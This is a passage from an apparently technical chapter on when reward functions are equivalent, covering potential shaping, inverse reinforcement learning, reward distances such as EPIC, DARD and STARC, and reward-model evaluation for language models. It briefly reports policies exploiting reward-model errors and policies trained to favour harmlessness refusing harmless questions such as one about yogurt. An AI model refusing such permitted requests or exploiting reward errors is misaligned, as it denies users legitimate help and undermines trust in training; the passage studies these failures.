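An evaluator who wants to know what a reward function favours has to look at returns, because shaped rewards can easily mislead when read one at a time. The move from B to C now has a reward of −4, as if the designer wanted to keep the agent away from C, and the move to B looks like the whole point of the task. Developers use shaping to reward the agent for getting partway, which can speed up learning when the original reward arrives only at the end.

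The terminal state needs a potential of 0. If C had a potential of 10, the route through B would return 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7 and the direct route 7.5, so their order would reverse. The agent would gain C's potential on arrival and never lose it, which favours arriving early. The need for a terminal potential of 0 also explains why adding a constant to every reward is harmless for the can robot but disastrous in a maze. The can robot runs forever, so adding 5 is the same as shaping with a potential of −50 in every state, since 0.9 × (−50) + 50 = 5. In the maze, the exit must have a potential of 0, so adding a constant to every reward until the agent exits is not potential shaping.

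Gleave and colleagues report that the 1999 result also has a converse. For any term that is not potential shaping, there is some reward function and some environment where adding the term means that no previously optimal policy remains optimal. So if a developer knows nothing about how the environment works, potential shaping is the only addition sure to preserve optimal behaviour. Gleave and colleagues therefore count two reward functions as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping. Such functions have the same optimal policies wherever the agent starts and whatever effects its actions have, as long as the discount rate stays the same.

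### Rewards that match in only one environment

If the environment is known and fixed, more changes to the reward function become harmless. Suppose the can robot makes one decision and then its task ends. It can search a room, where it has an even chance of finding a can, or it can wait, which earns a reward of 0.7 under either of two reward functions. One developer rewards results, giving 1 for finding a can and 0 for finding nothing. Another rewards effort, giving 0.5 for searching whatever the robot finds. The average reward for searching is 0.5 under both functions, so they rank all policies the same way, with waiting best.

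Suppose the robot moves to an office where a search finds a can 90% of the time. If the developer rewards results, searching now has an average reward of 0.9, which is higher than the reward for waiting. If the developer rewards effort, the reward for searching is still 0.5 and waiting is still best. The two reward functions called for the same behaviour in the first office only because of the odds of finding a can there.

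Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. It moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R_1(s, a, S')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R_2(s, a, S')\big] \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

where τ(s, a) gives the probabilities of the next state. A transition that never happens doesn't affect the average, so its reward can be anything.

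Skalse and Abate prove that, for given transition probabilities and a given discount rate, two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of potential shaping, next-state redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other. Many textbooks and programs avoid next-state redistribution by averaging over next states in advance, so that the rewards depend only on the state and action. This is harmless in one environment, but if the transition probabilities change, nobody can work out the new averages from the old ones alone.

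A small change in the environment can cause a large problem, because redistribution puts no limit on the size of the rewards. A function that gives 1,000 for finding a can and −999 for finding nothing also averages 0.5 at even odds. If the chance of finding a can rises to 51%, searching averages 510 − 489.51 = 20.49, which makes it far better than waiting. Skalse and Abate show that whenever two environments differ in their transition probabilities, however slightly, some reward functions that match in one have different optimal policies in the other. This result describes the worst case, and a developer with good reason to rule out such extreme rewards could expect small changes in the odds to matter less.

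The discount rate causes the same problem. Shaped and unshaped rewards favour the same behaviour only if the agent discounts at the rate used in the shaping. The table above used a rate of 0.9. Suppose an agent discounts at 0.4 instead. Under the original rewards, the direct route is better, with a return of 0.5 against 0.4 for the route through B, but under the shaped rewards the route through B is better, with 2.5 + 0.4 × (−4) = 0.9 against −1.5 for the direct route.

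### Reward models for language models

Answering a prompt is a one-step task for a language model if we treat the whole answer as one action. The prompt x is the starting state, and the task ends when the model produces an answer y. Suppose one reward model gives the score r(x, y) and another gives r(x, y) + c(x), where c depends only on the prompt. For example, the second might give three extra points to every answer, good or bad, to a question about cooking.

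This is potential shaping again, with a potential of −c(x) for each prompt and 0 at the end. It doesn't change the preferences that a reward model predicts between two answers to the same prompt, because c(x) cancels out of the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model.

The addition also has no effect on the policy that the usual training objective favours. Developers normally want a high reward without letting the model drift too far from a reference model π_ref, which is typically the model as it was before this stage of training. So for each prompt they maximise

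$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from π. It is 0 when the two models are the same and positive otherwise, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

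Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π*, so π* is the best policy. Adding c(x) to every score multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by e^(c(x)/β), so π* stays the same.

Multiplying the scores by a constant does change π*. Suppose the reference model gives two answers with equal probability, their scores are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time. Doubling the scores raises this to 88%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to more than 99.99%. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β. So two reward models can rank all policies by expected reward in the same way and still produce different policies under the same KL penalty.

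These results describe the exact maximum. In practice, training estimates its updates from samples and stops before reaching that maximum, so a large c(x) could make the estimates noisier unless the training method first subtracts something like the average score for the prompt.

The freedom to add c(x) also means that a reward model's scores may not be comparable across prompts. Suppose a company averages the scores for each kind of prompt to find where its chatbot does badly, and cooking comes out lowest. If people only compared answers to the same prompt, their choices don't show whether a typical cooking answer is worse than a typical law answer. The low average may come from the chatbot's answers or from an arbitrary c(x) that the reward model learned.

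### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The reward functions so far were given, but inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer one from the policy of an agent, such as an expert driver or a shopper. This requires an assumption about how the agent's policy depends on its reward. Skalse and Abate examine the three most common assumptions.

The simplest assumption is that the agent acts optimally. Its observed behaviour then determines the reward only up to having the same optimal policies, which is the loosest of the relations above. Even this requires seeing every optimal action in each state. If an agent always goes to A, its behaviour doesn't show whether it would prefer B or C if it had to choose between them.

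The other two assumptions allow for mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational agent can take any action, with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value. If A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and a parameter called the temperature is 1, the agent goes to them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. How often it mistakenly goes to B and to C shows that it values B above C, and by how much.

The third kind of agent maximises its return plus a bonus for entropy, or randomness, in its actions. Unlike the Boltzmann-rational agent, it allows for its own later randomness when it plans. In Skalse and Abate's example, a traveller can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. A Boltzmann-rational traveller judges the faster route as if she will catch every connection, while an entropy-maximising traveller allows for the chance that her own randomness will make her miss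 one, and may well favour the direct train.

For both kinds of noisy agent, two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and next-state redistribution. So if the model of the agent is right and the temperature is known, unlimited observation of a noisy agent is enough to determine how it ranks all policies in that environment. If only the temperature is wrong, the inferred reward is scaled by a positive constant, which doesn't change the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that no other kind of error in either model is guaranteed to preserve the ranking.

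#### The log-policy as a reward

One member of the class of possible rewards is always easy to find. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that the logarithm of the agent's own policy will do:

$$r(s, a) = \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

Suppose an entropy-maximising agent with a temperature of 1 has the reward log π(a | s). The value of a state is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, one for each action. If every next state has value zero, that sum is the sum of the action probabilities, which is 1, and log 1 = 0. Zero value in every state is therefore a solution, and it is the only one. Since no state is worth more than another, the agent considers only the immediate reward and takes action a with probability e^(log π(a | s)) = π(a | s).

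Suppose a robot can press one of two buttons. The left button opens the door to a charger and has a reward of 2, while the right button does nothing and has a reward of 0. If the robot chooses each button with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, it presses the left button 88% of the time. Using the logs of these probabilities as rewards gives −0.13 for the left button and −2.13 for the right. These rewards also differ by 2, so they produce the same behaviour.

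Any policy that gives every action some probability is therefore the ideal policy for some reward function, so finding a reward function that fits an agent's behaviour perfectly is no evidence that the agent has a goal in any interesting sense. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that imitating demonstrations by fitting a policy directly to them with maximum likelihood is equivalent to a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the candidate rewards are log-policies.

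The log-policy can still be useful. Van der Laan and colleagues show that, in the environment where the researcher observed the agent, it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, in units set by the temperature. It fails when the environment changes. If an electrician swaps the wires on the two buttons, a robot that values the charger should start pressing the right button, but a robot with the log-policy as its reward would keep pressing the left one. Before the swap, pressing left always took the robot to the charger, so no observation could have shown how much the robot valued pressing left without getting there.

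### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

We also can't infer from behaviour why an agent sometimes takes an option that looks worse. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that economists and machine-learning researchers use the same mathematical model but explain it differently. In the economists' version, the agent always takes the best option, but which option is best varies with private circumstances that the researcher can't see. In the machine-learning version, the agent's choices are random because it gets a bonus for randomness. With a suitable choice of units, both versions predict the same behaviour in every state, so we can't use records of states and actions to tell which is right.

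Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, take this to its limit. They let the researcher infer the reward and the agent's way of acting on it together. A planner p takes a reward function R and produces a policy, and the researcher looks for a pair that yields the observed policy, so that p(R) = π. For a deterministic policy, at least three pairs always work:

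- a planner that maximises reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that minimises reward, with a reward of −1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that ignores its reward and follows π, with any reward function at all.

A chess player who makes a move that loses her queen may want to win but have overlooked a threat. She may also want to lose and be choosing her moves skilfully to do so, or she may be moving by habit without caring who wins.

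Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as with plus and quus, doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any pair that yields π must be at least about as complex as π, because running the planner on the reward computes π. The three pairs above need only a description of π and a few fixed lines of code, so no pair, including the true one, can be simpler than they are by more than a small fixed amount.

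A fixed difference in program length may still matter. If every extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, 20 bits change the odds by a factor of about a million. But there is no particular reason to expect those bits to favour the true pair, because a realistic account of how a person plans has to describe her forgetfulness, her haste and the threats she tends to overlook, while the degenerate pairs leave all of that out. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a researcher has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that observations of behaviour alone cannot supply them.

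Reward models for language models depend on such an assumption. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people choose the answer they value more, with errors that get rarer as the difference in value grows. If raters tend to pick the longer answer because it looks thorough, but would regret the choice on a closer reading, the formula doesn't account for that kind of mistake, and the reward model will learn that people value length.

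Armstrong and Mindermann's result is about behaviour alone, but developers usually know more than that about a policy they trained. They know the training algorithm and can examine the weights, which gives them some evidence about how the policy turns goals into actions. They also know the training reward, but this is imperfect evidence of the policy's goal, because a policy can learn a goal that differs from its training reward.

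### Narrowing the class

If a researcher assumes a planner, observing the agent in several environments can rule out many rewards. Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues with showing this in 2021 for entropy-maximising agents. Suppose an entropy-maximising robot with a temperature of 1 works in the two offices from earlier and is rewarded for results. When the chance of finding a can is 50%, it searches 45% of the time, so it must value searching 0.2 less than waiting. When the chance is 90%, it searches 55% of the time, so it must value searching 0.2 more than waiting. The value of searching rose by 0.4 when the chance of a can rose by 0.4, so finding a can must be worth 1 more than finding nothing. A robot rewarded for effort would have searched 45% of the time in both offices.

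Even then, adding the same constant to the values of finding a can, finding nothing and waiting would not change any of the robot's choices. Observing the robot in more offices of this kind would not reveal such a constant. It also would not rule out a planner that ignores its reward, because such a planner can have the observed behaviour for every office built in.

The other way to narrow the class is to assume something about the reward. Economists often fix the reward of one action in every state, for instance by setting the reward for buying nothing to 0. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise this to fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy. They show that once this average is fixed, the policy and the transition probabilities determine a single reward for each state and action. In the button example, assuming that the right button has a reward of 0 changes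 the log-policy's values from −0.13 and −2.13 to the true rewards, 2 and 0.

That works because the right button actually gives a reward of 0. If it gave 1 and the left button gave 3, the robot would behave the same way and the method would still return 2 and 0. An assumption like this selects one member of the class, and the data can't show whether it is the right one. The result may be a good estimate of the agent's real reward if the assumption comes from independent knowledge, such as the fact that a customer who buys nothing gets nothing. If a researcher chose the assumption for convenience, it only provides a standard form for reporting the result.

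### Claims about what a policy pursues

Suppose an evaluator tests a policy in a simulated warehouse, finds that it nearly always does what a good maximiser of reward R would do, and reports that the policy pursues R. The tests support the claim that the policy acts as if it pursued R in that warehouse, but they support the same claim equally well for every other reward function that would produce the same behaviour there. Some of those functions are harmless variants of R, such as R with potential shaping. Others, such as a reward for pressing the left button whatever it does, would produce very different behaviour elsewhere.

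Whether this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to use the claim for. Skalse and colleagues give an exact condition. Let f(R) be the behaviour that a reward function R produces in the tests, and let g(R) be whatever the evaluator wants to predict. The tests are sufficient if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \text{for all } R_1 \text{ and } R_2.$$

If the policy will work in the same warehouse under the same circumstances, and the evaluator only wants to know what it will do there, the condition holds and the choice of reward function makes no difference. The condition usually fails if the company plans to change the layout.

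The same problem affects a common way of checking a learned reward function, which is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues point out that this check can reject a good reward function if the training algorithm fails to optimise it, and can pass a bad one if its faults don't show in the test environment. For example, the function that ranks C above B would pass in an environment where the agent can always get to A.

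A better way to test whether a policy pursues R is to identify the other reward functions that would explain its behaviour so far, then find situations in which they call for different actions from R. For example, the evaluator could block the way to A for the agent that goes there, or swap the wires of the robot's buttons. If the policy adapts each time as a maximiser of R would, the evaluator can drop the rival explanations that predicted other behaviour.

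If the policy doesn't adapt, the evaluator still has to decide whether the policy has a different goal or pursues R badly. If a robot keeps pressing the left button after the swap, its goal might be only to press that button, or its goal might be the charger and it hasn't detected the change. Letting the robot observe the result of each press for a while would help distinguish these cases, because a robot that can learn and has the charger as its goal should eventually try the other button.

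## How is the difference between two learned reward functions measured?

Two learned reward functions are almost never exactly equivalent. To be equivalent, one must be a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping, with the same multiple and the same potential at every transition. An environment with 100 states and four actions has 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but the multiple and the potential together have only 101 adjustable numbers. If two networks learn from different samples of noisy human judgments, their errors will almost never fit this form. An evaluator therefore needs a measure of distance that is 0 for equivalent reward functions and small for those that lead to similar behaviour.

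*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that the obvious measure, the square root of the sum of squared differences in reward, can be large when two reward functions rank policies the same way and small when they rank them in opposite orders. Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Multiplying these rewards by 100 doesn't change how they rank policies, but the original and scaled functions are 140 apart. Rewards of 0.01, 0 and −0.01 are only 0.03 away from rewards of −0.01, 0 and 0.01, which rank policies in the opposite order.

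### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes the irrelevant differences between two reward functions before comparing them. It has three steps.

The first step puts each reward function into a canonical form, which is the same for all reward functions that differ only by potential shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

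Here S and S′ are independent draws from some distribution over states, and A is a draw from some distribution over actions. The formula takes the reward for a transition, adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, and subtracts the average reward for leaving s. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers both the reward for the transition and the average reward for leaving s by 1, so the two changes cancel. Changes to the potential of s′ cancel in the same way, and the last term removes the constant that remains.

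Suppose a robot moves between a hall and a kitchen, with γ = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for going from the hall to the kitchen. A second reward function adds shaping with a potential of 0 for the hall and −4 for the kitchen. If both rooms are equally likely in the averages, the two functions have the same canonical form:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
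| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | −1 | 0.375 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 4 | 0.125 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 0 | 2 | −0.125 |

For the move from hall to kitchen, the original rewards give 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, and the shaped rewards give −1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.375.

The second step draws transitions from a coverage distribution, which the evaluator chooses, and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. Correlation ignores positive scaling, so a function and its double have a correlation of 1. The third step turns the correlation into a distance:

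$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 when ρ = 1, about 0.22 when ρ = 0.9, about 0.71 when ρ = 0, and 1 when ρ = −1. The two reward functions in the table have a distance of 0. Without the canonical form, their correlation would be −0.68 and their distance 0.92, as if they were nearly opposites.

Because of the square root, EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If each of ten updates moves a reward model by at most 0.01, the last version is at most 0.1 from the first. Gleave and colleagues also suggest using the inequality when querying the true reward takes a lot of resources. A benchmark's designers can build a proxy once that is within, say, 0.05 of the true reward. A learned reward function within 0.1 of the proxy is then within 0.15 of the true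 reward.

Outside benchmarks, there is usually no true reward function to compare a learned one with. Gleave and colleagues propose comparing reward models from different methods with each other and trusting the larger clusters, where several methods have arrived at similar results. This is reasonable if the methods make independent mistakes, but methods that all learned from raters who favour long answers could form a large cluster around the same error.

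#### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Regret is the return an agent loses by following a policy that is best under the wrong reward function. Gleave and colleagues prove that if π_A and π_B are optimal under R_A and R_B, then

$$J_A(\pi_A) - J_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B).$$

The norm ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the rewards. K is large enough that no transition is more than K times as likely under either optimal policy as under the coverage distribution. The theorem holds for environments the evaluator has never seen, as long as the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the optimal policies make there.

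The bound is very loose at ordinary distances. Suppose the rewards lie between −1 and 1, their norm is 1, γ = 0.9 and K = 10. The right-hand side is then 1,600 times the distance. No two policies can differ in return by more than 20, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below 0.0125, which requires a correlation above about 0.9997. It is mainly useful for showing that regret goes to zero as the distance does.

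A large EPIC distance doesn't mean that using the wrong function would do harm. In an environment where actions affect neither the reward nor what happens next, every policy has the same return, so regret is always zero. Gleave and colleagues conclude that no distance between reward functions can put a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments.

### DARD and impossible transitions

Because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, it evaluates rewards on transitions between any two states, including transitions that cannot happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A network that learned rewards from real movements was never trained on anything like this, so its output there is close to arbitrary. EPIC still includes such outputs in the canonical form, so it can assign a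 large distance to two networks that agree on every possible movement.

Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of how the environment works to draw the next states:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where S′ is a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. Potential shaping still cancels, and the remaining steps are the same as in EPIC. The last term can still involve a slightly unrealistic transition, because nothing guarantees that a single step leads from S′ to S″. Wulfe and colleagues found that learned reward functions were not very sensitive to this. In two simulated settings, one with several agents navigating and one with a robot arm, they report that DARD predicted the performance of trained policies significantly better than EPIC and other baselines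 did.

DARD needs a good transition model, which may itself be learned, and an environment that stays much the same. It is often fair to assume that physics won't change, but if a delivery robot gets access to a lift, journeys that were impossible become routine, and DARD may have ignored how the two reward functions treat them. Wulfe and colleagues accept that someone who doesn't know the dynamics could justifiably regard two reward functions as different even if they differ only on impossible transitions.

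### STARC and two-sided bounds

EPIC and DARD remove potential shaping and positive scaling. In a fixed environment, next-state redistribution (moving reward between an action's possible results without changing the average) is harmless too. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that removes all three. Skalse and colleagues give a simple canonical form for it:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S') - V^\pi(s)\big],$$

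where V^π(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy π, such as choosing at random. The result is how much better it is to take action a and then follow π than to follow π from the start. The next steps are to divide these values by their overall size and measure the distance between the two sets.

One of the two developers rewards the can robot for finding cans, and the other rewards it for searching. When half of searches succeed, searching is worth 0.5 on average and waiting 0.7 under both reward functions, so choosing at random has an expected return of 0.6. Subtracting this gives canonical values of −0.1 for searching and 0.1 for waiting under both functions, so the STARC distance is 0. If the robot moves to an office where 90% of searches succeed, the canonical values under the first developer's reward function become 0.1 for searching and −0.1 for waiting. The values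 under the second developer's function don't change, so the distance rises to its maximum.

Skalse and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound. Suppose someone replaces policy π₁ with π₂ because R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly. Let W be the most that such a replacement can lose under R₁, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. For every STARC distance d, there are positive constants L and U such that

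$$L \cdot d(R_1,R_2) \;\le\; W \;\le\; U \cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

The upper bound ensures that no replacement loses much reward when the distance is small, and the lower bound ensures that some replacement does when the distance is large. This is compatible with what Gleave and colleagues said about arbitrary environments, because a STARC distance is specific to one environment. Any other distance with both bounds can differ from STARC only by constant factors, so Skalse and colleagues do not expect anyone to improve on it substantially.

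EPIC lacks even the upper bound in this form, because its theorem bounds regret relative to the size of the rewards rather than the range of returns. Suppose two reward functions both give 1,000 for finding a can and −999 for finding nothing, at even odds, but one gives 0.7 for waiting and the other 0.3. Searching earns 0.5 on average, so waiting is best under the first function and worst under the second. Their EPIC distance is still nearly 0, because the difference of 0.4 is tiny compared with the rewards for searching. This small distance is partly justified, since EPIC is meant to apply across environments, and both functions strongly favour searching if the chance of finding a can rises to 51%.

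#### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues generated small random environments with 32 states and four actions, compared 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, and calculated how well each distance correlated with regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, and 0.856 for the STARC distance that measures size and distance in the same way as the other two. With a different way of measuring size and distance, the correlation for EPIC's canonical form fell to 0.052. These correlations may not hold for learned reward functions in realistic environments.

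Skalse and colleagues also tried a simulated task called Reacher, whose states and actions vary continuously. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, but the distance can still be estimated from samples. The estimates put several alternatives to the original reward function in the expected order: 0.90 for a shaped version, 1.26 for a version with a second target, 1.38 for a random function and 1.71 for the negative of the original. But the true distance to the shaped version is 0. They think the error arises because the calculation adds up absolute values, which turns all noise into extra distance. An evaluator who gets an estimate of 0.9 should therefore first check what the same procedure gives for two functions known to be equivalent.

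### Accuracy on ranked pairs

For language models, evaluators usually compare a reward model with people, who rank answers rather than score them. Most benchmarks therefore report accuracy, the proportion of answer pairs that the reward model orders correctly. Accuracy doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by a positive constant, or when a constant is added to all the scores for a prompt. It also doesn't reflect the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, which affect the ranking of policies.

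Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that these gaps matter for training. Their central quantity is reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the answers of a particular policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Suppose a policy gives two answers with equal probability. If one reward model scores them 1 and 0, the variance of the reward is 0.25. If another scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the variance is 0.0001. Both models have the same accuracy because they rank the answers in the same order.

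To see why variance affects training, take a policy with one adjustable number for each answer, where raising the number makes that answer more likely. The effect of a small increase on the expected reward is proportional to

$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big),$$

where r̄(x) is the policy's average score on the prompt. Answers the policy rarely gives contribute little because the first factor is small. If all the common answers have scores close to the average, the second factor is small for them, and training has almost nothing to work with.

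Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the average variance. This holds for both the true reward and the reward model's own scores. In the example, the variance is 2,500 times smaller for the second reward model, so the minimum time is about 14 times longer.

Multiplying the second model's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example, but it may not in practice. A reward model can spread its scores widely over answers the policy almost never gives, while scoring the policy's usual answers almost the same. Training also estimates each update from a sample of answers, and scaling up the rewards scales up the noise in that estimate. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change the pattern of results.

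A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, and some almost completely inaccurate one makes it fast. The inaccurate model gives a high score to a single good answer and ranks all the others in the wrong order. With a million possible answers, it correctly ranks only the pairs that include the good answer, which are two in every million pairs. Training still quickly makes the good answer more common, provided the starting policy already gives it reasonably often. The proof assumes that the policy has a separate parameter for each answer and that updates are exact rather than estimated.

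#### The experiments

Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, with different reward models. They used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the true reward, so "accurate" here means agreeing with ArmoRM rather than with people. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. A sixth ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing their variances. The table shows three of the five trained models, the sixth model and ArmoRM itself.

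| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Dataset answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed version raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell, because the policy began to exploit their errors.

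After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were only a handful of reward models and one was deliberately made perfectly accurate but with low reward variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

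Reward variance depends on both the policy and the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another. Razin and colleagues found this when they trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models with four public reward models. The reward model that scored lowest on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest gains in its own reward, but those gains did not carry over to the true reward because the reward model was inaccurate.

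Equally accurate reward models can train very different policies for at least two reasons. They can differ in how far apart they score the policy's common answers, which changes the speed of training. They can also score different answers incorrectly, and an error on an answer that training makes more common does more damage than an error on one the policy never gives.

### Choosing the best of several answers

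A reward model can also improve answers without any training. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so the squeezed version of ArmoRM would make the same choices as ArmoRM. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N selection.

When accuracy is less than perfect, it matters how the errors are distributed. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 items, each with four answers in different styles. For each answer, a language model wrote a prompt that only that answer suits. For instance, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits a terse, formal answer, while a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop suits a chatty one. The best reward model preferred the right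 answer in 69.97% of pairs, averaged across four kinds of task, compared with 50% for guessing. It ranked the right answer first of four about 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Picking the right answer from four means getting three comparisons right. If the errors were independent, a pairwise accuracy of 70% would give 0.7³, or 34%. The actual figure is higher because errors tend to cluster on the same prompts. A pairwise accuracy of 70% can give anything from 10%, if nearly every prompt has exactly one error, to 70%, if the errors all fall on the same prompts. Zhou and Li also tried several ways of getting scores from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model. Two of these had the same pairwise accuracy on chat prompts, 60.75%, but one picked the right answer from four 36.9% of the time and the other 40.5%.

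These results concern how well reward models adapt to a requested style, so a reward model that does badly on RMGAP could still be good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers.

### A reward model that favours refusals

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, report a case in which two reward models for the same objective lead to different conclusions about what training produced. They trained language models to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", using one reward model for harmlessness and another for helpfulness. They then scored the same answers with reward models they had not used in training.

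On the HH-RLHF dataset, policies with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused risk-free questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave these refusals positive scores, while the held-out one gave them negative scores. This difference in sign could be meaningless by itself, because each prompt's scores can include an arbitrary constant. But Lee and colleagues also found that, as the weight on harmlessness increased beyond a certain point, the policies' held-out scores for both harmlessness and helpfulness fell, which a constant can't explain.

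The problem did not appear on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts, where refusing is the correct response. An evaluator who compared the two harmlessness models only on harmful prompts could easily have concluded that they were interchangeable. A held-out reward model is not necessarily right when it disagrees with the training one, but refusing to answer the question about yogurt clearly has no safety benefit.

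### Which test fits which use

Two reward functions can rank every pair of answers the same way but have different effects in training. ArmoRM and its squeezed version, for example, give the same rankings but train a policy at different speeds. Two reward functions can also have the same ideal trained policy but give different results when used to filter answers, because adding a constant to the reward can leave that policy unchanged while changing which answers pass a fixed cut-off.

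Pairwise accuracy is a suitable test for a reward model that will only compare two answers at a time, if the test pairs resemble the ones it will be used on. For best-of-N selection, the evaluator should measure how often the reward model picks the best of N answers, using answers from the same language model that will write them in practice. If the reward model will filter answers by a cut-off score, the evaluator should test the scores themselves at that cut-off.

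If the reward model is for training, the evaluator should measure its accuracy and reward variance on answers from the policy to be trained. Training may produce new kinds of answers that these measurements don't cover, so a short training run is also worth doing, with people or a held-out reward model scoring the results. The prompts should include some where the rewarded behaviour would be a mistake, such as harmless questions for a reward model that favours refusals.

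For agents that act over many steps, a STARC distance is the best choice when the evaluator knows the environment and can sample from it. DARD suits learned rewards when the environment's dynamics will stay the same, although it has no proven bound on regret. If the environment may change in unknown ways, EPIC is the safer choice, but only if the reward functions give sensible values for transitions that are impossible now and may become possible later.

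## Do different weights make a different policy?

An evaluator who has two model files can compare the weights without running either model. Under the strictest structural criterion, two networks are the same only if they have the same architecture and identical weights. The usual check is to compare hashes, which are short codes computed from each file's contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Identical files always have the same hash, and the chance that two unrelated files share one is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

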